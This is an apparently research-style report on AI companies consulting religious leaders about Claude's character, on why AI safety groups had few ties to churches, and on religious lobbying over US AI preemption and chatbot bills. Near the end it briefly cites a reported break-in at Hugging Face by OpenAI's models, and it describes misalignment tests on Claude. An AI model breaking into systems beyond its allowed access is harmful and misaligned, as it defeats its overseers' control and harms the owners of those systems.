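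It does look impossible if the two answers have to go into one message. Claude could instead ask the user what she believes and reply in those terms, as a hospital chaplain might. But somebody still has to decide what Claude should say to the many users who believe nothing in particular.

The other topic was how to think about Claude itself. Staff showed the visitors messages in which the model had called itself broken and said it had uninstalled itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*, the discussions also covered whether an AI could be a "child of God". One participant said that some employees didn't want to rule out that they had made a creature they owed something to, while others found that idea unhelpful. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*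 quotes the same participant as saying some senior staff became visibly emotional.

### Has any of this changed the models?

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), published that May, says the company had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it didn't name. Anthropic hoped the conversations would inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for.

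Anthropic described trying out one idea from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The discussion kept returning to how other people help us behave well. Someone under pressure to do wrong can turn to a mentor, who acts as a sort of outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model could use something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

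Claude tended to call the tool just before taking a consequential action. When the researchers built the tool into the model's decision process, they found "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several of the company's internal tests. They don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. If most of it came from the pause, a blank message might help nearly as much.

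This is the best evidence that the conversations have been useful for safety, but it isn't strong. Anthropic ran the tests on its own model and gave no figures in its announcement. The idea, which a psychologist with no religion could have suggested, came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character. The company didn't say whether any of them were clergy.

### An AI company at the encyclical's launch

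Anthropic also took part in the Vatican's launch of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. Chris Olah, whom Fortune (2026) called a self-declared atheist, spoke from the same platform as Pope Leo. Anthropic says he was invited to speak and doesn't claim to have helped write the encyclical.

Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed money, competition in research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore wanted outside critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing.

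Olah asked for the Church's help with three questions in particular. One was how poor countries will share in the gains if AI replaces much human labour, since a few rich nations do most of the development and no mechanism exists for spreading the proceeds. Another was what a flourishing life would look like once AI is everywhere, and the third was what AI models are.

It isn't clear why the Vatican chose Anthropic, which hasn't signed the Rome Call. Green thought the company's earlier contact with religious people might have helped. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has attended Vatican meetings with AI developers, warned against treating the invitation as a blessing on the company.

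The Vatican had already been talking to technology companies for about ten years, partly through private meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have all had contact with the Vatican.

### Expertise, trust or publicity?

The companies' defenders say the companies need religious leaders' expertise. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended the March meeting, points out that philosophers and theologians have spent 2,000 years on how to shape character, which is now an engineering problem. The meetings fit this explanation fairly well, because a company that only wanted publicity wouldn't need two days of argument about souls, under rules that stopped people from revealing who had said what.

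Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, doubts that religion is the best place to look for answers. She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered that there weren't any, and is now trying religion to handle ethically ambiguous situations.

Public trust is another possible motive. Shields notes that religious leaders have billions of followers, and Anthropic says it also wants to use the conversations to share its view of AI's effects and what should be done about them. A pastor who spends two days with Anthropic's engineers will hear the company's account of AI, and his congregation will probably ask him about it. Nobody seems to have measured whether these meetings make believers trust the companies more.

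Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute saw some public relations in the consultations, but he also credited some people at the companies with "an earnest questioning". A cynic could point to the timing, since the March meeting came within weeks of President Trump cancelling Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract in February 2026. The 14 Catholic scholars who backed the company in court included Green, who had commented on its constitution.

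But the constitution, published in January, named the clergymen, so Anthropic's outreach started before it lost the contract. The quarrel may have given the company more reason to publicise contacts it already had.

McGuire and Sullivan both left the March meeting convinced that the company's interest was genuine. They may well be right, but sincerity matters less than it seems to, because Olah himself argued that sincere people in his position still bend to incentives. McGuire appears to agree with Olah. He told journalists after the launch that "capitalism needs human guidance", and Catholic Times reported that he was sceptical of the industry regulating itself and wanted transparency first.

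### Can religions agree on what to tell a chatbot?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Averaging works badly for many moral questions. For example, some religions forbid pork, some forbid beef and some allow both, and averaging these rules would not settle what a cook should serve.

In October 2026, the Associated Press asked scholars of religion about the idea for a report that Business Standard published as *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objected that the companies seem to treat a religion as a rule book, which suits religions built around scripture, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza,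 a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, feared that AI would mix the traditions until none of them made sense.

Some participants and conservative Christians have similar doubts. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the New York roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". In *AI Gets Religion. (And It Doesn’t Get Religion at All.)*, a column for the evangelical ministry Focus on the Family, Parker (2026) asked which religion the companies had in mind and whether a machine can learn morals at all.

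Anthropic replies that it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition and wants it to draw on religious, secular and political views with equal rigour. It says it mainly wants careful thinking about how good character forms. That is a decent answer to Gerson, because people who disagree about God may still agree that habits, mentors and honest self-examination make someone better. But it doesn't help with the despairing user, since what Claude should say to her depends on which doctrines are true, or at least on which ones she accepts.

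The Faith-AI Covenant has a harder task than Anthropic because it needs a text that everyone will accept. The easiest way to get agreement is to make the text as vague as the Rome Call, which companies could sign without giving up any product.

### Should anyone be building these systems?

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complains that people assume companies will build the technology and discuss only how to make the result good, when they should first be asking "whether we want to be building these things at all". Chowdhury calls the consultations a distraction at best.

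Olah's speech supports Baker's complaint. He said that leaders of different faiths and cultures shared a deep conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". Baker questions the premise that it is coming. A religious leader who accepts that premise can still give useful advice about grief or children, but she has conceded the point that campaigners for a ban most want her to contest.

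Shields gives two reasons: regulation can't keep up with AI, and most of the people building it want to do it right. If she is right about the pace, talking with the engineers may achieve more this year than a bill would. But voluntary norms work best on companies that already want to behave well, and they leave the others free to race ahead.

Anthropic concedes in the constitution that many good and reasonable people disagree with its strategy. It could also argue that how a model should behave is partly a question of whether people can control it. Anthropic tells Claude in the constitution not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, which is close to what safety advocates want from any powerful system. Theologians can help decide what character Claude should have, but they can't ensure that training produces it, and the company admits that training may fail to do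 so.

### Do the consultations help safety advocates or compete with them?

So far the two kinds of outreach often involve the same people. Cootsona's network has worked with Anthropic and received money from the Future of Life Institute. Latter-day Saint leaders took part in the Salt Lake City meeting the institute supported, and their church sent representatives to the New York roundtable. Clergy who learn from engineers how little anyone understands these models may find the safety advocates' warnings easier to believe.

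The competition is for religious leaders' attention and perhaps their loyalty. Few of them know much about AI, and those who do have time for only so many meetings. A company can offer them a say in how a model talks to millions of people, which is more flattering than a request for a signature. Cootsona took the title of his article from a song in the musical *Hamilton* about wanting to be in the room where powerful men make deals. He concluded that AI has no single room like that, and that the results would be uncertain even if Anthropic took all of his network's advice.

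A priest who hopes an AI company will invite him back might criticize it less, though there is no clear example of this. Green praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models in autonomous weapons, then pointed out that the company hasn't permanently ruled out such weapons and says only that the technology isn't reliable enough yet.

These loyalties haven't been seriously tested. Anthropic's chief executive lobbied against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed, so on that issue nobody had to choose between the company and the cause. A bill to halt the training of more powerful models would be a harder test for Anthropic's religious advisers if safety groups supported it and the company didn't.

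## Does secular membership explain the thin ties to churches?

Secular membership probably explains part of the distance between AI safety groups and churches, but nobody has shown how much. Campaigners with few religious friends were less likely to think of asking a pastor for help. But they also leaned heavily left, spent their early years courting experts and officials, and had few staff to spare. Any of these could have kept them away from churches even if half of them had been believers. One largely secular organisation won the support of prominent religious leaders less than a year and a half after it started trying.

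### What counts as a thin tie?

An outsider could count most ties between churches and AI safety groups, such as staff who move between them, joint statements, grants, and invitations to each other's events. By these measures, there were almost no ties before 2024 and there are still few, most of which involve the Future of Life Institute.

Another measure is the delay between the first church statements on AI and the first outreach, but its length depends on which statement is counted. The institute's first religious essays came five years after the evangelical statement of 2019 and 11 months after the Southern Baptist resolution of 2023. Neither the statement nor the resolution discussed losing control of AI. Evangelical leaders close to the president did discuss it in their letter of May 2025, a year after the institute began approaching religious thinkers. So it isn't obvious that safety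 advocates ignored churches that already shared their main worry.

If secular membership caused the thin ties, they would have been stronger had more members been religious and nothing else changed. But believers differ from non-believers in many other ways. A movement with more Southern Baptists would also have more Republicans and more people in Alabama. If that movement had stronger ties to churches, we couldn't immediately tell which difference was responsible.

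### How secular membership could keep churches away

The simplest mechanism is that people ask favours of people they know. If an AI safety organisation drew ten employees at random from effective altruists, about 9% of whom are Christian, it would have a 39% chance of employing no Christians. If it drew them from American adults, two thirds of whom are Christian, the chance would be about 1 in 50,000. Still, about six in ten organisations drawn from effective altruists would have at least one Christian to ask, although that person might not know any church leaders.

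*How large is the community of Christians involved in effective altruism?* reports a survey in which respondents most often heard about effective altruism from a personal friend (33%). If most members' friends are secular, news of the movement will reach congregations slowly.

Language could put off believers who do hear of it. Hautala, an Orthodox Christian who helps run EA for Christians, discusses this in *How receptive are different Christian groups to EA*. One commenter on the essay thought that effective altruists can seem to offer technological solutions to sin, which Christians see as a spiritual problem, and expected many Christians to recoil from attempts to calculate how much a chicken's welfare matters compared with a human's. A pastor who wanted to learn about AI risk might stop reading after coming across such a calculation first.

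EA for Christians' *Results from a survey of 400 Christians on EA related topics* gives only partial support to another common assumption, that Christians distrust the movement's moral theory. The group surveyed practising Christians under 65 in Britain and the United States in mid-2022. About 55% agreed that the right thing to do is always what helps everyone the most, which is close to a definition of consequentialism. But only 13% thought it acceptable to cause harm when necessary to help others.

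Their priorities differed more clearly from those of AI safety advocates. When asked which causes they would refuse to support with their own money, 28% chose existential risk and 4% chose global health and poverty. When asked which cause most needed extra donations, about half ranked extreme poverty and poor health in developing countries first. Human extinction came first for 8%, and disasters that would probably not kill everyone, such as pandemics and nuclear war, came first for 13%.

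That preference would make sense for people who believe God won't let humanity die out. Hautala argues that belief in the Second Coming needn't stop anyone from working to prevent extinction, because in the Bible God often carries out his plans through human beings, and might do so here. But EA for Christians surveyed no non-believers for comparison. Plenty of atheists would also rather give to a malaria charity than to a think tank that works on extinction risk, so we can't attribute the 28% to religion.

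Finally, religious people may feel out of place. Hautala recalls meeting perhaps two other Orthodox Christians in effective altruism, though he thinks geography explains much of this. He has also heard of Catholics who find the movement somehow Protestant, even though it is mostly atheist.

He finds that very conservative Protestants are the group most clearly missing from effective altruism. He suggests several reasons, including that they tend to keep apart from unbelievers, that they rely more on authoritative sources than on open inquiry, and that the movement is rare at universities like Bob Jones, a fundamentalist college in South Carolina. He also mentions the movement's liberal, left-leaning culture. He calls much of this speculation, and he is writing about effective altruism in general, not about jobs in AI safety.

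### Is it politics instead?

In *EA Survey 2022*, 76.6% of respondents placed themselves on the left and 2.9% on the right. In 2024 the figures were 70% and 4.5%. The imbalance is greater among respondents in the United States, which David Moss, one of the survey's authors, put at 77% to 2.1% in 2022, or about 37 to 1. He compared this with two groups of Americans. Among those aged 18 to 29, 34% call themselves liberal and 23% conservative, and among those with postgraduate degrees, 36% are liberal and 27% conservative. Youth and education therefore fall far short of explaining the imbalance.

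The political labels may exaggerate the gap. One reader argued that educated city dwellers call themselves left-wing partly to show which group they belong to, and that most effective altruists are really technocratic liberals who would have got on well with moderate Republicans of an earlier generation. But a Republican pastor who visits a meeting with 37 left-wingers for every right-winger is unlikely to ask about this distinction.

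Politics is a serious alternative to secular membership as an explanation for the thin ties to churches. Two thirds of white evangelicals are Republicans, so a movement with almost no Republicans would have few white evangelicals even if its members had no objection to their religion.

We could separate the effects of secularism and politics by looking at groups that are religious but not conservative. Only 7% of Black Protestants are Republicans. If politics were the main barrier, AI safety groups should have found it much easier to work with Black churches than with white evangelicals. There is little sign that they did. The best-known Protestants to sign the superintelligence statement were evangelicals, one of whom had advised Trump's first campaign. But campaigners may have sought allies whom Republicans would listen to because Republicans held the White House and Congress.

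Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Black Americans were less likely than the average American to have heard of effective altruism, but they tended to like the idea more once they had read a short description of it. Neither religious belief nor conservative politics explains that combination very well. It looks more like the result of a movement spreading through universities and friends.

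Secular conservatives are the other useful comparison. If religion were the main barrier, safety advocates should have had good relations with them, but according to at least one conservative, they didn't.

### A conservative's complaint

Geoffrey Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, wrote that most AI safety advocates lean left and "seem to be ignoring many potential allies on the Right". Miller is a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative and has warned about AI for years. About 1,200 people registered for the conference, including Trump administration staff, and Miller thought most would call themselves Christians.

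He told them that artificial superintelligence would be disastrous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on what would happen even if humanity survived, because he finds that many people dismiss the risk of extinction. For instance, he warned that if machines did all the work, families would live on welfare and husbands would no longer be breadwinners. He says he got good questions and plenty of interest from conservative media.

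Miller also attacked rationalists, though they had been warning about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone. He said they were among those, along with "tech bros" and venture capitalists, who expected superintelligence to be a new saviour and god. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong reader, replied that he had expected to applaud the talk but didn't see how it could build a coalition. He thought anyone who liked the talk would trust AI safety researchers less.

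Miller answered that laws and treaties wouldn't be enough, and that people had to attach a moral stigma to anyone building such machines. He added that many rationalists and effective altruists were naive and that the AI industry was manipulating them.

He described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists". Someone who dislikes that description may not know whether the liberalism, the atheism or the Bay Area bothers him. Politics and religion aren't separate causes of such a listener's dislike, so a survey that tried to measure each on its own could give a misleading answer.

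AI risk isn't a very partisan subject. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats rated most causes more highly than Republicans did, with a wide gap on climate change but only a small one on AI risk. If conservatives distrust AI safety groups, it is probably more because of who belongs to them than what they warn about.

### Have conservatives heard of effective altruism?

People can't join or reject a movement they've never heard of. In the discussion of the 2022 survey, Moss said that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. The figures come from *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, Moss and Jamie Elsey's report on an April 2022 survey of 6,130 American adults.

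Many people claim to recognise a term when they don't, so Moss and Elsey asked them to explain it and then judged the answers by two standards:

| Standard for having heard of it | Democrats | Republicans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive: a vague but broadly accurate explanation | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Stringent: an explanation that clearly shows familiarity | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.9 to 1 |

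"About twice" is therefore right for the stringent standard and a little high for the permissive one. Both ratios are far below 37 to 1. If Republicans who heard of effective altruism had joined as readily as Democrats, the movement would have had roughly one Republican for every two Democrats. Party and ideology aren't quite the same, but that distinction can't explain much of the difference. Most of the gap must arise after people hear of the movement, because Republicans are less interested, feel less welcome or leave sooner.

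In 2025 Rethink Priorities found that the gap in awareness between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed slightly, and that only 1% to 2% of adults had really heard of effective altruism, even by the looser standard. When people who hadn't heard of it read a short description, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans responded positively, and only 10% of Republicans responded negatively. Approving of a description is much easier than joining a group, but the public doesn't seem to reject the idea on principle.

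The published results don't break awareness of effective altruism down by religion, but they do contain one hint. Moss and Elsey asked about various public figures, and people who knew of effective altruism were more likely than others to recognise most of them. But they were less likely to have heard of T. D. Jakes, a popular evangelical preacher. Effective altruists and evangelicals apparently don't follow the same people, so each group may know very little about the other.

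### A small field that courted experts

Until about 2023, AI safety advocates mostly tried to persuade researchers, company executives and officials. That was reasonable when warnings about AI sounded like science fiction to most people, because a professor's signature would add more credibility than a pastor's. But the advocates neglected nearly everyone else. When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2025 to bring new groups into AI safety, it listed unions and parents alongside religious groups. The advocates' own atheism can't explain why they overlooked unions and parents.

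The field also had only about 400 full-time staff worldwide in 2022, many of them researchers. If one in 50 staff had worked on relations with the public, there would have been eight people to deal with every union, charity, church and mosque in the world. A more religious field of the same size might have assigned more of those eight to churches, but the ties would still have been thin.

Churches also help explain the thin ties. They could have contacted AI safety groups themselves, but before 2023 few pastors would have had any reason to. Some religious bodies did take up AI on their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Latter-day Saints had guidance on using AI before technology companies approached them, but a church can write rules for its own use of AI without help from safety campaigners.

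### Could effective altruists reach religious conservatives under their own name?

Effective altruists were arguing about this before most of the outreach began. One reader of *EA Survey 2022* thought Christian conservatives would need separate institutions. The reader who imagined Bible verses on bednets thought fairly light rebranding might be enough. He noted that World Vision's gift catalogue lets donors buy chickens for a poor family, which can eat some of the eggs and sell the rest. He saw this as a way to give the family money indirectly, in a form that people who dislike handouts could support. Someone objected that World Vision's donors mainly care that it's Christian.

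A third view is that the movement could behave better. *How effective altruists can be welcoming to conservatives*, written by a liberal, argued that many conservatives want to do good more effectively and that there were easy ways to make them comfortable. One person in the 2022 discussion was less hopeful. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and conferences, had once asked him for suggestions, and he never heard back.

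Much of the argument was about concern for strangers. Several participants thought conservatives would rather help their own family, neighbours and country than people abroad, so bednets would appeal to them less. But one participant pointed out that AI is different, because a machine that killed everyone would kill your family too. He also guessed that religious conservatives might be more suspicious than average of AI and big technology companies. If so, a secular movement should find it easier to work with conservative churches on AI safety than on global health, if somebody the churches trust explains it.

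The groups that later approached churches mostly avoided the question by not using the name "effective altruism". The Future of Life Institute approached them as an AI safety organisation, and AI and Faith is a separate network with its own name. This is partly what the pessimists recommended, but secular donors paid for some of it, and nobody had to build a new movement first.

### Why did it go so quickly once somebody tried?

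The superintelligence statement that Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti signed came only 17 months after the Future of Life Institute's first religious essay. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has no religious affiliation either, finished its course for churches and mosques less than two years after announcing the project. It said at the launch that religious leaders often want to address AI but lack good materials suited to their communities. If that is right, churches lacked information and weren't refusing to deal with secular people.

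This is strong evidence that a secular organisation can win religious allies, but weaker evidence about why it took so long to try. Secular staff may have been slow to think of churches and then found them easy to approach. The institute also succeeded partly by hiring a believer, which supports the theory that personal contacts matter. And it began with leaders who were already interested in AI, who are likely to be the easiest to win over.

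Secular membership can't explain why outreach to churches took off when it did, because the membership seems to have hardly changed. Surveys suggest that effective altruists were about as secular in 2022 as in 2018, and there is no sign of a sudden influx of believers into AI safety groups before 2024. By the time outreach grew, ChatGPT had made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, the field had more staff and money, and campaigners had decided that politicians needed to feel more public pressure. Secular membership could still help explain why the ties were so thin to begin with.

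### What would settle it?

No study has yet isolated the effect of religion, though two fairly cheap ones would help. In the first, an AI safety group would write to about 600 churches and offer to send a speaker. It would choose at random whether each letter came from a Christian on its staff or from a colleague who said nothing about religion and, separately, whether the letter mentioned a Republican or a Democratic supporter of AI safety. If 10% of churches accepted the colleague's offer and 18% accepted the Christian's, 600 letters would probably be enough to detect the difference. The results would also show whether the politician's party mattered more than the writer's faith, and whether this differed between white evangelical and Black churches.

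That experiment would only measure how churches respond, and the bigger obstacle may have been that nobody contacted them. To study that, a researcher could ask AI safety organisations when they first contacted a church, a union and a parents' group. If they contacted unions and parents' groups years before churches, the organisations' lack of religious members would be a likely reason for the delay. If they contacted all three at about the same time, their early focus on experts would explain the delay better. The Future of Life Institute's record slightly supports the second explanation, since it started its religious programme the year before it offered grants for work with unions and parents. But it is only one organisation, and it may have talked to unions earlier without announcing it.

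## Have religious allies changed AI policy?

Religious groups opposed two failed attempts in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI. State attorneys general, state legislators and child-safety campaigners opposed them too, so both would probably have failed anyway. The clearest sign of religious influence is a Senate bill on chatbots, because a network of religious and technology advocates reportedly helped to shape its text. Evangelical and Catholic appeals haven't persuaded the White House to accept binding rules on powerful AI. Nearly everything religious groups have helped to win concerns children or states' rights, not loss of control over AI.

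### The ten-year moratorium

Preemption means a federal law that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the industry's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Opponents reply that Congress has passed very few AI laws, so blocking the states would leave companies with hardly any rules. AI safety advocates had another reason to object, because states were more likely than Congress to regulate the most powerful models. California did so in September 2025, when it required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

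In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Senators changed it so that states would have to stop regulating AI to get certain federal broadband funds.

On 23 June the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress and called the broadband condition "coercion". The signers included Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, an imam at Duke University, and the heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. They argued that people close to a community often know best what it needs, and that states try out policies that later become national. They also wanted a strong federal law, provided it didn't displace state laws. They asked for protections for children, workers and people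 whose likenesses were used to make pornography. They wrote that Congress was being called "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos", and they didn't mention losing control of AI.

Eight days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin understates the support it had, because Ted Cruz of Texas, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it too once it was going to lose. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with him on a five-year version with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children. She pulled out a day later and said the wording could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She may have been thinking of her many evangelical voters, but concern for country musicians and worried parents would explain her decision just as well.

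### The defence bill

That autumn Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators can use it to pass measures that would fail on their own. President Trump endorsed the plan, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office to Democratic senators (2025).

The faith leaders sent a second letter on Monday 24 November, with 43 signatories. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* credits it to the Word & Wisdom coalition, which shares many members with Logos & Sofia and whose name is an English translation of that group's. Most of the text came from the June letter. The signers included nearly 20 rabbis but no Catholic bishops. Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group, also signed, as did people from Faith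 Matters and Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint projects that had received money from the Future of Life Institute.

Faith leaders were among many groups that opposed the measure. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties sent their own letter the same day (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). A day later, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general warned Congress about scams, chatbots that feed delusions and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) had also voted by a large majority to oppose the measure.

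Republican leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December. They decided this in private, so there is no roll call to study. A Republican congressman could have heard from his state's attorney general, legislators and clergy within two days, and any of them might have changed his mind.

### Preemption in 2026

Trump then turned to measures that didn't need a vote in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces what followed:

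| Date | Proposal | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | In May Colorado replaced its AI law before courts had ruled on suits from the department and from Elon Musk's company xAI |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress hasn't passed one |
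| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes to treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt some state laws | Trahan is rewriting it |

Two victories in Congress didn't fully protect state laws, as happened in Colorado. The privacy group EPIC complained that the state's new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, because the governor had wanted to revise the old law since he signed it. Still, a pastor who had helped defeat the moratorium by influencing votes in Congress couldn't do the same when the Justice Department went to court.

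The FRONTIER Act is the closest Congress has come to a compromise. A June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill applies only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would bar states from imposing new requirements that AI developers disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents.

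In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan then announced "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes.

Floor preemption is close to what the faith leaders requested in June 2025, a federal law that would "strengthen—not supplant" the states. But nearly half of the country's attorneys general also asked Congress, in September 2026, to regulate AI without overriding the states (Steele 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*). The governors asked for something similar two months later (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The election probably explains Trahan's rewrite better than any letter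 does.

### Do legislators credit faith leaders?

The claim that religious leaders influence members of Congress comes from Chris MacKenzie, who runs communications for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that works on AI safety. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, a TIME article (Chow, 2025), quotes him as saying that some members, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith", and that faith leaders therefore have "a real impact" when they speak to them.

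This is plausible, since few Republicans can safely ignore white evangelical voters. But MacKenzie is not a neutral source, because his organisation publicised both the faith leaders' letter and the state lawmakers' letter. He also named no member who had changed a vote.

Legislators who explained their opposition to preemption tended to give other reasons. The Congressional Progressive Caucus cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Markey warned in his letter of harm to children, workers, the electricity grid and the planet. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" and called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Even IFA, a Christian prayer group with reason to credit believers,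 published an account that gave child-safety advocates much of the credit for the 99–1 vote.

Politicians rarely name the people who lobbied them, so this doesn't prove that faith leaders had no effect. A senator might hear about chatbots from her pastor and then talk in public only about children. A politician can also praise religious leaders and then do something else. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, told the New York Times that the American government wasn't equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. His administration spent the next year and a half trying to override state AI laws that many religious leaders wanted to keep.

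### Chatbots and children

Religious groups have a stronger claim to have influenced policy on chatbots. Before a House hearing in late 2025, the National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith groups in asking lawmakers to ensure that chatbots steer troubled users towards connection and hope.

Michael Toscano, a Catholic who directs the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, runs the Faith Family Technology network with Brad Littlejohn. Policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders of many faiths meet weekly through the network. Chow reports that its members wrote and circulated letters against preemption and were in private contact with the team behind War Room, Steve Bannon's podcast, which led much of the opposition to the moratorium on the right. They also formed a working group that "shaped the final text" of the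 GUARD Act, Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. Hawley wants to ban such companions for children and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human.

Helping to write a bill is more direct than signing a letter, and easier to check, because anyone with the successive drafts could see what the group had changed. Chow gives no examples of the changes. Hawley had been attacking technology companies for years, so he would presumably have introduced a similar bill anyway.

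By April 2026 the bill was due for a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it on. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that families who say chatbots harmed their children wrote to four leading senators just before the markup. Bereaved parents don't need clergy to vouch for them, but clergy have supported some of these parents. Father Michael Baggot, who teaches in Rome, offered counsel to Megan Garcia, one of the best-known campaigners, whose son killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot.

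### The White House and binding rules

In May 2026 religious conservatives joined a group called Humans First in urging Trump to order safety tests for the most powerful models before release, a request much closer to what AI safety advocates want. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the signatories included dozens of pastors and regional activists, along with Bannon, Toscano and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. They compared the risks to those of nuclear material and said companies couldn't be trusted to police themselves.

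They also wanted the government to approve each model. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* noted that officials who favoured testing models hadn't supported government approval. By September Trump was calling the alarm over AI a "hoax".

Catholic leaders had little more success with him, though they focused mainly on Congress. On 2 June, the Jesuits of the United States and Canada wrote to congressional leaders about what the pope's new encyclical meant for AI policy (Desciak, *Jesuits to Congress*, 2026). The bishops had written a year earlier. According to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026), they wanted human oversight of weapons and of hiring and firing decisions, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI.

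On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails", according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. At the bishops' November meeting, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose promised that their new task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", according to WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*. The mention of "development" matters to safety advocates because most religious lobbying has been about use. The bishops have not yet explained which guardrails they mean.

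Incidents at AI companies seem to have moved legislators more than the clergy did. The day before the bishops' visit, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for immediate action on AI oversight. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the members cited recent incidents, above all the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as warning shots before "true catastrophes". The House was about to recess through the midterm elections, so it could not act on the letter quickly.

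Trump had few reasons to give way. The Constitution bars him from a third term, so evangelicals can't punish him at the next election, and many of them agree with him about the race with China, including the South Carolina pastor who preached that "AI wants to be God". Littlejohn told Chow that a growing number of conservative Christians are realising they don't share the administration's enthusiasm for acceleration, but he based this on his own impression.

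### What are religious Republicans worth in a Democratic Congress?

The midterms changed how much religious allies could matter. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They don't need conservative pastors' help to pass an AI bill in the House, but ending a Senate filibuster would take four Republican votes even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

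A few dozen Republicans who listen to their churches could therefore decide whether a binding law passes. Such a vote would be a fairer test of MacKenzie's claim than the 99–1 vote, because these legislators would have to defy their own president, and nobody could say they were just voting with everyone else. The bill's subject would also matter, since a Republican who defied Trump over children's chatbots wouldn't necessarily do so over audits of powerful models.

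### The risks of alliance

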